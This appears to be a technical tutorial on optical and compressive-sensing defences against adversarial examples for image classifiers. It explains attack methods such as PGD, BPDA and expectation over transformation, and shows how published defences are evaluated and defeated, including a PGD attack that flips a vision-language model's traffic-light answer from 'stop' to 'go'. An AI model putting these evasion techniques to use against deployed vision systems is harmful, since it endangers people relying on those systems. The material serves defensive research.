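# Optical defences against adversarial examples and their limits

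## Adversarial examples, and the places where an attacker can insert them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, get it wrong. The alteration is called the perturbation, usually written δ, and in images it can be so slight that people hardly notice it. An optical defence tries to remove, scramble or expose the perturbation before a digital classifier processes the image. It does this by placing an optical component, such as a single-pixel camera, a coded mask or a scattering medium, in the path of the light.

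Nearly all the vocabulary of the subject comes from software, where researchers have attacked and defended image classifiers in earnest since about 2014. Researchers use the same terms for optical defences, which can look stronger than they are in most of the same ways as software defences.

### A small classifier in numbers

A hypothetical classifier labels grey pictures of 100 × 100 pixels as dogs or cats. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and has its own weight. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. A positive score means "dog". The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability of "dog". In this example, every weight is either +0.04 or −0.04, and a photograph of a cat scores −2, which gives a 12% probability of "dog".

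An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This is about two and a half steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. If we ignore the few pixels that are already fully black or white, the 10,000 changes together raise the score by 4, from −2 to +2, and the classifier now gives the cat image an 88% probability of being a dog.

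Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.04, a hundredth as much, because steps in random directions mostly cancel out. A classifier can therefore handle grainy pictures very well and still misclassify this one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in general, a step of ε in each of n pixels moves the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. They tested this on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued more broadly that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

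*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes that claim. The formula suggests that bigger images are easier to attack, but the paper reports that the same 3s and 7s, enlarged to 200 × 200 pixels, were no more vulnerable than before. The scores of ordinary images also grow with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to them. The formula explains well how an attack on a linear model works, but it gives a designer no reason to think that taking fewer measurements is enough to make a camera safe.

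### Limits on a perturbation

Researchers limit the size of the perturbation, because otherwise an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, which would not count as an attack. They measure the size with a norm, which is a single number. The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

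The attack on the cat has an L∞ norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 1 and an L0 norm of 10,000. Another attacker could get the same +4 by switching 100 well-chosen pixels from black to white or from white to black. That perturbation has an L∞ norm of 1, an L2 norm of 10 and an L0 norm of 100. It is conspicuous, like specks of dirt or a small sticker, but it leaves 99% of the pixels unchanged.

A defence that handles one of these perturbations need not handle the other, so a robustness figure means little without the norm and limit used to measure it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a network which resists dense perturbations, which spread over the whole image, may be much weaker against sparse ones, and that the available benchmarks do not cover the sparse case. The usual benchmark is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard.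 It allows an L∞ change of 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel, for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the much larger ImageNet collection.

### How attackers find the perturbation

For a linear classifier, the weights show an attacker how to change each pixel. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives how fast the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) rises as each pixel gets brighter. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to use the gradient. Under an L∞ limit, it works as follows.

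1. Start from a random point within the distance ε of the original image.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or beyond black or white. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

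In symbols, x(t+1) = Proj[x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))], where y is the true class. (The attacker climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether PGD might miss much worse perturbations than the ones it finds. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This led them to conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will hardly do better than PGD, though an isolated worse perturbation could still exist.

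The method also works on newer systems. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a model that answers written questions about pictures. The model first answered "stop" when asked "should I stop or go?" about a picture of a red traffic light. The attack then altered the pixels over 20 steps of PGD, and by the eighth step "go" had a higher score than "stop".

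### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much. PGD as described needs a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design, its weights and all details of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, runs PGD on it and uses the result against the real target, without needing to query the target first.

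Transfer attacks work because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but they work less well than direct attacks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks, though the network was the same in both tests. Any defence that relies on a secret, such as an unknown optical pattern, moves the attacker from white-box attacks towards transfer attacks, so some of its apparent strength will come only from the attacker knowing less.

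An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. It is the most important test of a defence, and it is hard to do properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. A common fault in those evaluations was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

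### Gradient masking, and two ways around it

Gradient masking is the most common reason a defence looks stronger than it is. PGD fails because the defence leaves it no useful direction to follow, but the classifier is as fragile as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes: steps that have no proper derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

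An optical camera can produce all of these unintentionally. Its detector rounds light measurements to whole numbers, and its patterns may change at random with every exposure. If a computer recovers the image in hundreds of iterations, the attacker has to differentiate through each one. The optics themselves are less of an obstacle, since a weighted sum of light with known weights is as easy to differentiate as the cat-and-dog classifier.

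Athalye and colleagues list several signs of obfuscated gradients. A single-step attack may succeed more often than PGD, a black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, random sampling may turn up adversarial examples that PGD missed, or a larger ε may not raise the success rate. The last sign is that an attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation. Such an attack should always succeed, so if the defence still holds, the attack is broken.

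Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a method for attacking defences that include steps without a derivative. Suppose a defence g cleans up the image before the classifier f sees it, so that the system computes f(g(x)). The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass to compute the gradient. If g(x) looks much like x, the simplest stand-in is one that leaves the image unchanged. The attacker then takes the gradient of f at the cleaned image and applies it to the original. This gradient is slightly wrong each time, but it is good enough over many iterations. A camera designed to produce a recognisable picture of the scene meets the condition g(x) ≈ x, so BPDA is an obvious attack to try against it. BPDA is still used to test software defences, for example in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial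 Purification* (2025), which concerns defences that clean an image with a generative model.

Expectation over transformation, EOT, deals with randomness. The attacker draws the defence's random choices r many times, computes the gradient for each draw and follows the average:

∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_{r_i}(x)

The result is a perturbation that works on average over the defence's possible random choices. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes these choices, but not which one it will make this time. This technique is now the standard tool against randomised defences, but Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented it to keep perturbations effective under changes in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise. They used it to print a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

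The RobustBench leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use any randomness, or run an optimisation loop at inference, on the grounds that these traits usually obstruct attacks without adding much robustness and that no standard test for them is reliable. A compressive camera with random patterns and iterative recovery breaks at least two of these rules, so its users have no leaderboard to consult and must look at which attacks have actually been run.

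### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence that has held up best is also the plainest. In adversarial training the developer runs PGD on the training images and teaches the network the right answers for the results. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the worst permitted δ for each image. The outer minimum represents the developer, who picks the network's weights θ so that even the worst case does little harm. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obstructed gradients. Adversarial training did not, and the claims made for it held up.

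*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 186 such networks from RobustBench and shows how much the method has improved. It measures this by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

| Test and L∞ limit | Most robust network, unaltered images | Same network, under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
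|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% to 75% since 2017, but networks still misclassify one attacked image in four, and the protection lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Part of the gap in the last column comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

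The newest network in the collection dates from 2024, so stronger ones may exist outside it. As *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, the entries also differ in size, training budget and use of synthetic training images, which makes it hard to tell how much the training method contributed. Every robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking also depends on the chosen limit, ε. When they varied it on CIFAR-10 under the L2 norm, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

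Even so, a new defence has to meet this standard. An optical defence that reports 90% accuracy against a transfer attack on handwritten digits has not beaten a network that keeps 75% on CIFAR-10 against a white-box attacker. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude that particular defences work against particular attacks and that none works against them all.

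### From the object to the classifier

The discussion so far has treated the image as a list of numbers that the attacker edits. A camera produces those numbers in several steps. Light falls on an object, and a lens gathers what the object reflects. In an optical defence, the light then reaches a modulator. A detector converts the light into electrical readings, a computer stores them, and the classifier works on the stored data.

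A spatial light modulator (SLM) is a panel whose pixels change the amplitude (in effect, the brightness) or the phase of light under computer control. Liquid-crystal panels can set intermediate levels, while a digital micromirror device is a fast type that only switches light on or off. It is a chip covered with microscopic mirrors, each of which tilts one of two ways to send its share of the light either towards the detector or off to the side.

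A single detector behind the mirrors measures the sum of φ_i · s_i, where s_i is the brightness of the scene at mirror i and φ_i is 1 if that mirror is on and 0 if it is off. This is the same kind of sum as the cat-and-dog classifier's score, and the addition happens optically.

An attacker can act at every point along the way.

| Point | What an attacker can change | Does the change pass through the modulator? |
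|---|---|---|
| Object | Its surface, with paint, a sticker or a printed patch | Yes |
| Light | The illumination, with a projector, a laser or a shadow | Yes |
| Lens | The glass, with a translucent film | Yes, if the lens stands before the modulator |
| Modulator | The patterns, through the computer that controls them | The filter itself is now the attacker's |
| Detector | The readings, by electrical interference | No |
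| Stored data | The raw readings or the finished image | No |
| Classifier | Its weights or its code | No, and this is sabotage of the model, which needs no adversarial example |

The first three rows are scene-side attacks: the change happens to the object or the light before the sensor. Changes to the recorded data after the sensor are data-side attacks. Write s for the scene and A for everything that the optics and the recovery software do to it. After a scene-side attack the classifier receives A(s + δ). After a data-side attack on the finished image it receives A(s) + δ, and A never touches δ. Hardware can filter only what passes through it. However good the optics, a change to the stored file afterwards goes straight to the classifier. (If the attacker alters the raw readings of a compressive camera, the recovery software still acts on the change. The modulator does not.)

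So the value of an optical defence depends on who the attacker is. It does nothing against an intruder in the computer, but it might help a good deal against someone who can put a sticker on a road sign. The survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues has a long table of attacks that use patches, clothing, projected light and sound.

Scene-side attackers, by contrast, lose some of the perturbation in two steps, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. The printer and paper blur the perturbation when it is made, and the camera then samples it again at whatever angle and in whatever weather it is seen. Tiny pixel-by-pixel changes often do not survive, so physical attackers mostly use bold patches that people can see but may not find suspicious.

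The faint, dense perturbations studied in the software literature are mostly a data-side threat, which optical hardware cannot filter. The perturbations that do reach the hardware tend to be large and local. A laboratory test can hide this difference if the experimenter computes a faint perturbation with full pixel control, displays the altered image in front of the camera and lets the optics filter it. The test assumes an attacker who can set every pixel of an image but must present it to the camera from outside. Such attackers may exist, for instance where a camera photographs a screen, but results against them are weak evidence of how a defence would perform against stickers.

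### Why anyone would defend in optics

Optical defences are attractive because they are fast and use little energy. A lens or mask computes weighted sums as light passes through it, without a processor, and a fixed mask or scattering layer needs no power. The full system may lose these advantages. Modulators and detectors need power, and a single-pixel camera has to show its patterns one after another, which takes longer than an ordinary snapshot. If software then takes a second to recover the picture, the optics' nanosecond speed makes almost no difference to the total time.

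The third attraction is secrecy. Anyone who copies the files of a fully digital network gets all of its weights. If one layer is a piece of frosted glass, that layer's parameters are not stored in any file, and software cannot read them out. This is called parameter obfuscation, and it is the claim most specific to optics. It rules out the simplest white-box attack, because the attacker cannot compute an exact gradient through a layer whose parameters are unknown.

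An attacker may still be able to estimate the optics' parameters even if nobody can read them out. An attacker who can send images through the optics and record the outputs can fit a substitute model, then use BPDA or a transfer attack. The defender has to collect the same kind of input-output pairs to train the digital layers behind the optics, and an attacker who stole those pairs could fit a substitute to them just as well.

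## How compressive sensing removes a perturbation, and what it leaves

A compressive camera takes fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, and a computer fills in the rest by assuming that the scene resembles an ordinary picture. This assumption can also filter out an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation that changed the label from cat to dog in the previous section consisted of tiny changes scattered over 10,000 pixels. Ordinary pictures contain very little such texture, so a program that reconstructs only ordinary pictures should remove most of the perturbation.

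### Sparsity and recovery

An image is sparse if a few numbers describe it. Images are rarely sparse as raw pixel values, but a change of basis usually helps. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG files use, writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes of brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine checkerboards (high frequencies). The amount of each pattern is its coefficient. In a typical photograph, a small share of the coefficients carries nearly all the energy, meaning the sum of the squared values. An image with at most k non-zero coefficients is k-sparse. Real images are only approximately k-sparse, and the part outside the k largest coefficients is the remainder.

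Write x for the clean scene, a list of n pixel values, and δ for a perturbation that an attacker adds to it before the camera. The camera records

y = Φ(x + δ)

where Φ is the measurement matrix. It has m rows, one for each pattern on the modulator, and m is smaller than n. This leaves m equations for n unknowns, which infinitely many images satisfy, so the computer needs a rule for choosing one.

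Basis pursuit chooses the solution with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Suppose there are two unknown coefficients and one reading, a + 2b = 4. The pairs (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all fit, and their L1 norms are 4, 3 and 2. Of all the solutions, (0, 2) has the smallest L1 norm, and it has only one non-zero entry. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give (0.8, 1.6), which has two. Minimising the L1 norm tends to produce sparse answers in larger problems too. If the readings are noisy, the computer allows the readings predicted by its answer to differ from the actual ones by up to η.

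Iterative hard thresholding reaches a sparse answer by a more direct route.

1. Start with an estimate of zero everywhere.
2. Compute the readings that this estimate would produce, and subtract them from the real ones.
3. Multiply the mismatch by the transpose of Φ, which turns it back into an image, and add that to the estimate.
4. Keep the k largest coefficients and set the others to zero.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate settles.

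Compressive sampling matching pursuit (CoSaMP) is a closely related algorithm. In each round it picks 2k promising coefficients, adds them to those it already has, fits the whole set to the readings by least squares and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

### What the guarantees promise

None of these methods works for an arbitrary Φ. If Φ gave two different sparse images the same readings, no program could tell them apart. The usual safeguard is the restricted isometry property, which requires Φ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse vector u:

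(1 − r)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Φu‖² ≤ (1 + r)‖u‖²

with a small constant r. Random matrices have this property with high probability once m reaches some multiple of k·log(n/k).

Given the property, basis pursuit has a stable-recovery bound. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, use it in this form, for an r below 0.624 on 2k-sparse vectors:

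error ≤ (C/√k) · (L1 norm of the remainder) + D · η

The error is the L2 distance between the true coefficients and the recovered ones, η is a limit on the L2 norm of the noise in the readings, and C and D depend only on r. The bound holds for noise of any shape, which matters here because an attacker chooses the noise deliberately. But the bound only keeps the error in proportion to the noise. It doesn't require D to be smaller than 1, so it doesn't guarantee that recovery will shrink a perturbation.

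A perturbation limited in its L0 norm, such as a hundred specks of dirt, needs separate treatment, because even a few pixels that flip from black to white make η large. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas proposed a method in 2018. An image made of few frequencies is spread over many pixels, unlike the specks, which cover few pixels but many frequencies. The computer can therefore treat the image and the specks as two unknowns that are sparse in different bases, recover both and discard the specks. The brightness of the specks matters little as long as they are few.

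Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) proved guarantees for this scheme and extended it to other norms. Their recovery bounds cover iterative hard thresholding and basis pursuit under L0 noise, basis pursuit under L2 noise, and the Dantzig selector, a related L1 method, under L∞ noise. They tested the resulting defence, the Compressive Recovery Defense, on L0, L2 and L∞ attacks. The defender has to know which kind of attack to expect, because each has its own recovery method.

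### Choosing a recovery method without knowing the attack

Gupta and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates the kind of attack from the image. It works in rounds and keeps a score for each of four recovery methods, CoSaMP and three versions of basis pursuit that differ only in how much mismatch they allow. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the settings give an allowance of 0.3 for L1 and L2 attacks, about 1.1 for L∞ attacks and 2.25 for L0 attacks.

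1. It picks a method i at random with probability p_i = (1 − g) · exp(s·S_i)/Σ exp(s·S_j) + g/4. Here S_i is the method's score so far, s sets how strongly scores count, and g is the share of picks that ignore the scores.
2. It runs the method and keeps the k largest coefficients, 80 of 784 for a digit.
3. It subtracts the recovered image from the one it received, which leaves a residual.
4. It checks whether the residual fits the method. A small residual suggests no attack and favours CoSaMP. A large residual concentrated in a few pixels suggests an L0 attack. In the remaining cases the size of the largest entry decides between L2 and L∞.
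5. It raises the method's score if the residual fits and lowers it if not.

The rounds end when one method's probability exceeds 0.8, the residual is close to zero, or a time limit is reached. The method with the highest score is then selected, or CoSaMP if no score is above zero.

The next table gives classification accuracy after recovery. It also includes the scores that Gupta and colleagues list for Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence as a comparison. A dash means they list no score.

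| Attack | MNIST, adaptive algorithm | MNIST, Dhaliwal and Hambrook | CIFAR-10, adaptive algorithm | CIFAR-10, Dhaliwal and Hambrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.45% | 99.17% | 84.41% | 84.9% |
| One gradient step | 93.9% | – | 75.33% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | 99.75% | – | 76.0% | – |
| Basic iterative method (much like PGD) | 99.7% | 74.7% | 78.66% | 49.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 86.46% | 92.4% | 75.53% | 72.3% |
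| Saliency map attack, L0 | 94.9% | 55.9% | 71.6% | 67.3% |

Most of the attacks had cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy to below 2%, so the recovery looks impressive. The samples are small, though, with 1,000 digits and 250 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The larger weakness is that the attacks were not designed to defeat the recovery step. Gupta and colleagues call them white-box, but they computed the perturbations against the unprotected classifier and then ran their algorithm on the results.

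On MNIST, accuracy was 99.75% on digits altered by PGD, higher than on unaltered digits. On both datasets, a single gradient step also did more damage than 40 steps of PGD, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. These results probably arise because PGD fits its perturbation closely to the classifier without the recovery step, and recovery then disrupts that fit.

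Gupta and colleagues checked for gradient masking by comparing one-step and iterative attacks on 15 images and confirming that an attack with no limit on the perturbation always succeeds. They also argue that choosing the method at random makes the system hard to reverse-engineer, but they did not try expectation over transformation, which is designed to handle that kind of randomness.

### From image error to label

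Even a perfect bound on the error in the recovered image would not determine which label the classifier gives. The cat-and-dog classifier's 10,000 weights of ±0.04 have an L2 norm of 4, and the photograph of the cat scores −2, so the photograph lies 2/4 = 0.5 from the boundary between the classes. An error of norm 0.5 that lines up with the weights raises the score to zero. A random error of the same norm barely changes the score, although the reconstruction error is just as large.

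To protect the label, recovery has to bring the error below the classifier's own margin, the size of perturbation that it tolerates unaided. Peck and Goossens (2024), in *Robust width*, state this as a theorem. They describe Φ by two numbers, α and ρ: if Φ shrinks a vector to α times its length or less, the vector must be far from sparse, and ρ sets how far. If the classifier tolerates any perturbation of L2 norm up to τ, then recovery protects the label against a perturbation of norm ε whenever

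2ε/α + 4ρE ≤ τ

where E measures how far the image is from being sparse. For a perfectly sparse image E is zero, and the guaranteed tolerance with the defence in place is ατ/2. That improves on τ only if α is greater than 2.

Peck and Goossens say this too, but the result they use to show that random Fourier measurements qualify covers only α below 1/3. With α = 1/3, the cat photograph's guaranteed tolerance would fall from 0.5 without the defence to 0.083 with it, so the guarantee, though correct, is of no use to a defender. Peck and Goossens conjecture that better constants are possible, but any bound of this type will still need a classifier that already has some margin. No filter can protect an image right on the boundary unless the filter also changes the labels of some unaltered images.

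Their experiments gave much better results than the theorem suggests. They put a recovery step with random Fourier measurements in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and attacked the whole system with a white-box method suited to randomised defences. Under an L∞ limit of 4/255, the best combination kept 53.5% accuracy (± 5.8 points), compared with 70.5% on unaltered images. The strongest adversarially trained network in their comparison kept 59.6%. With three other classifiers behind the same kind of recovery step, accuracy under attack was between 27% and 43%.

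The 53.5% may be optimistic. In the black-box tests at 8/255, perturbations transferred from another network cut the best combination's accuracy to 37%, while an attack that queried the defended system directly left it at 58%. A direct attack should be at least as effective as a transferred one. Peck and Goossens attribute the gap to the weakness of the query attack, which is plausible. Accuracy against transferred perturbations also stayed at 37% when the limit rose from 8/255 to 32/255, although perturbations four times as large should reduce it further.

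### Fewer measurements remove less

It is tempting to think that a camera which records less of the scene also records less of the perturbation. A worked example shows the reverse. Take a picture of n = 784 pixels with k = 40 non-zero coefficients in an orthonormal basis, one whose patterns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The example is an idealisation: the picture is exactly sparse, the computer knows in advance which 40 coefficients to look for, the detector adds no noise, and the entries of Φ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. (A digital micromirror device can only display zeros and ones.)

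Suppose first that the camera records all 784 pixels and the computer keeps the 40 coefficients. A random perturbation spreads its energy evenly over 784 coefficients, so 40/784, or 5.1%, of that energy remains. The perturbation's norm is the square root of its energy, so it falls to 0.23 of its original value.

Now let the camera take m random measurements instead. Split the perturbation into a, its part inside the kept coefficients, and b, its part outside them. Write Φ_S for the columns of the measurement matrix that act on the kept coefficients, Φ_R for the other columns, and c for the picture's true coefficients. The readings are

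y = Φ_S(c + a) + Φ_R·b

The computer fits the 40 coefficients to the readings by least squares:

ĉ = (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹Φ_Sᵀy = c + a + (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹Φ_Sᵀ · Φ_R·b

The part a is unchanged. The new last term is the part of the perturbation that should have been removed. It leaks into the kept coefficients because the computer has to fit all the readings with only 40 numbers.

The size of the leak follows from a standard result. For a Gaussian Φ, the vector Φ_R·b consists of m independent normal values with variance ‖b‖², and it is independent of Φ_S. The expected energy of the leak is then ‖b‖² times the expected trace of (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹, which is k/(m − k − 1) as long as m exceeds k + 1. A random perturbation with total energy 1 has on average k/n of it in a and (n − k)/n in b. The cross term between a and the leak averages to zero. Adding the two energies gives the fraction that survives:

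(k/n) · [1 + (n − k)/(m − k − 1)]

With m = 392 measurements, half the number of pixels, the bracket is 3.12, so 15.9% of the energy survives and the norm falls to 0.40. With m = 196, the bracket is 5.8 and the norm falls only to 0.54. At m = 2k + 1 = 81, the formula gives exactly 1, so the recovered picture contains as much perturbation as the scene did. With fewer measurements than that, recovery makes a random perturbation larger.

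*Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (Arias-Castro and Eldar, 2011) analysed the general effect, called noise folding. Each reading is a sum over the whole scene, so it collects noise from every coefficient, including the many that are zero in the picture. The paper showed that for the usual random matrices, noise in the scene acts like noise in the readings with n/m times the variance. The bracket above approaches n/m when m is much larger than k and much smaller than n. For a picture of a million pixels with 10,000 readings and 100 kept coefficients, the bracket is 102 and n/m is 100.

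The example assumes the computer already knows which coefficients matter, but in practice it has to find them. According to *Damping Noise-Folding and Enhanced Support Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (2013), the noise amplified by folding makes the large coefficients harder to locate as well as to measure. The figures of 0.40 and 0.54 therefore make the camera look better than it is.

The filtering comes from the sparsity assumption, and undersampling weakens it. The software versions are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues use a complete transform with as many measurements as pixels, so their defence does not undersample and involves no folding. Peck and Goossens used a search program to tune the share of Fourier measurements retained, which came to between 76% and 92% for their four ordinary classifiers. A single-pixel camera that saves time by taking a quarter as many readings as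 pixels loses part of the filtering.

### A perturbation inside the kept coefficients

So far the perturbation has been random, but an attacker who knows which coefficients the computer keeps can put the whole of δ inside them. Then b and the leak are both zero, and the recovered coefficients are c + a, so the whole perturbation remains whether the camera takes 784 measurements or 81. No choice of Φ changes this, because the recovery program cannot separate the perturbation from the picture when both are built from the same patterns.

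An attacker who also knows Φ can do better still. Recovery turns 784 numbers into 40, so it removes 744 independent directions and keeps 40, which Φ determines. A random perturbation has 40/784 of its energy in those 40 directions, however many measurements the camera takes. The bracket in the formula is the average factor by which recovery then multiplies that energy. If the attacker puts all of δ in those directions, recovery removes none of it and still stretches it. The table shows the norm of the perturbation that reaches the classifier when the original perturbation has norm 1.

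| Measurements | Random δ | δ inside the kept coefficients | δ fitted to Φ (root-mean-square over the 40 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels, recorded directly | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 392 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 196 | 0.54 | 1 | 2.41 |
| 81 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.43 |

The strongest of the 40 directions enlarges a perturbation at least as much as the average, so with 392 measurements a well-informed attacker can expect the camera to enlarge the perturbation by a factor of 1.77 or more. This is a reason to keep Φ secret, but secrecy doesn't help in the third column's case, where the attacker only needs to know the basis and roughly which coefficients matter.

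Still, having to work inside a few coefficients limits the damage an attacker can do, since the most damaging perturbation for a given classifier will usually lie mostly outside them. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues calculated this effect for a linear classifier whose input images keep only their K largest coefficients out of N. They compared two attackers under the same L∞ limit ε. One knows the weights w but not the filter, and follows the signs of w, as in the attack on the cat. The other also knows the filter, so it projects w onto the kept coefficients and then follows the signs of the projection.

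Marzi and colleagues proved that, for weights drawn at random, the filter cuts the first attacker's effect on the score to about K/N of its original size. The second attacker's effect is larger than the first's by at most a factor that is a power of log N, if the basis patterns are small and local, as wavelets are. They then tested a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.25.

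| | No filter | Filter that keeps 2% of wavelet coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker who knows the weights | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker who knows the weights and the filter | 0% | 94.62% |

This is the best evidence here that sparsity by itself can weaken an informed attack. But the task was easy, with two classes and a linear classifier, and 2% of the coefficients were enough to tell the classes apart. Classifying photographs into a thousand classes requires far more detail, and the attacker can use every extra coefficient the filter keeps. Marzi and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell as the filter kept more coefficients.

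Marzi and colleagues' second attacker also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change which coefficients the filter keeps. That holds if the smallest kept coefficient is larger than 2Mε, where M is the largest L1 norm of any basis pattern. When the filter kept a larger share of coefficients, the condition failed and the informed attack became weaker than the uninformed one, because it targeted the wrong coefficients. They say an iterative attack would easily do better, but they did not run one.

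Compressive sensing keeps mostly low-frequency DCT coefficients, so the obvious attack is a perturbation made of smooth, broad changes in brightness. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier compressive defences were designed on the assumption that the attacker would use high frequencies, where people are least likely to notice a change. They cite work by Guo, Frank and Weinberger and by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, who found that perturbations restricted to low frequencies are more effective and transfer better between networks.

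Gupta and colleagues model the attack in the frequency domain, so their equations cover perturbations at any frequency. But their algorithm ends by keeping the k largest coefficients, which can still contain a low-frequency perturbation. They did not test such a perturbation, arguing that images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels are too small to have a varied range of frequencies.

Designers can't filter out the low frequencies instead, because these contain most of the image. Peck and Goossens add that adversarial perturbations are not reliably concentrated in either low or high frequencies and that their structure depends heavily on the dataset. A defence that removes a fixed band of frequencies therefore protects only against attacks that use that band.

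## The single-pixel camera as a defence

Everything in the previous section can run as software on an ordinary photograph. Kravets, Javidi and Stern (2021), in *Compressive imaging for defending deep neural networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed moving the measuring step into the optics by taking the picture with a single-pixel camera. The scene and any perturbation in it then go through the compressive measurement before a digital image exists. The paper also claims that the measurement encodes the image, and that this prevents counterattacks.

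### How the camera takes a picture

A single-pixel camera has only one light detector, so it needs many exposures to capture a scene. *Single-Pixel Imaging via Compressive Sampling* (Duarte, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) describes a design based on a digital micromirror device, the chip of tilting mirrors from the first section. The defence adds a classifier at the end of such a camera.

1. A lens forms an image of the object on the mirrors, so that each mirror receives the light of one pixel.
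2. A computer tilts the mirrors into a pattern, which is one row of the measurement matrix Φ.
3. A second lens gathers the light from all the "on" mirrors, and the detector records the total as one number.
4. The computer stores the number and shows the next pattern. After m patterns it has m readings, y = Φ(s + δ), for a scene s with a perturbation δ.
5. A recovery program looks for a sparse picture that would have produced these readings.
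6. The classifier labels the recovered picture.

Suppose there are only four mirrors, and the scene is dark except for a spot of brightness 6 on the third mirror. With all four mirrors on, the reading is 6. With only the first two on, it is 0, so the spot must be on the third or fourth mirror. With only the first and third on, it is 6, so the spot is on the third. These three readings give all four pixel values because the program uses the fact that only one pixel is bright. The saving grows with the size of the picture, and 21 readings of this kind would locate a single bright spot among a million mirrors. Real scenes contain far more than one spot, so they need many more readings, but the principle is the same.

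No single reading looks like a picture, and a perturbation at one point of the scene affects every reading taken while the corresponding mirror is on. Some designs skip step 5 and train the classifier on the readings themselves. This saves time but leaves out the sparsity assumption, which provided the filtering described in the previous section.

### The 2021 experiments

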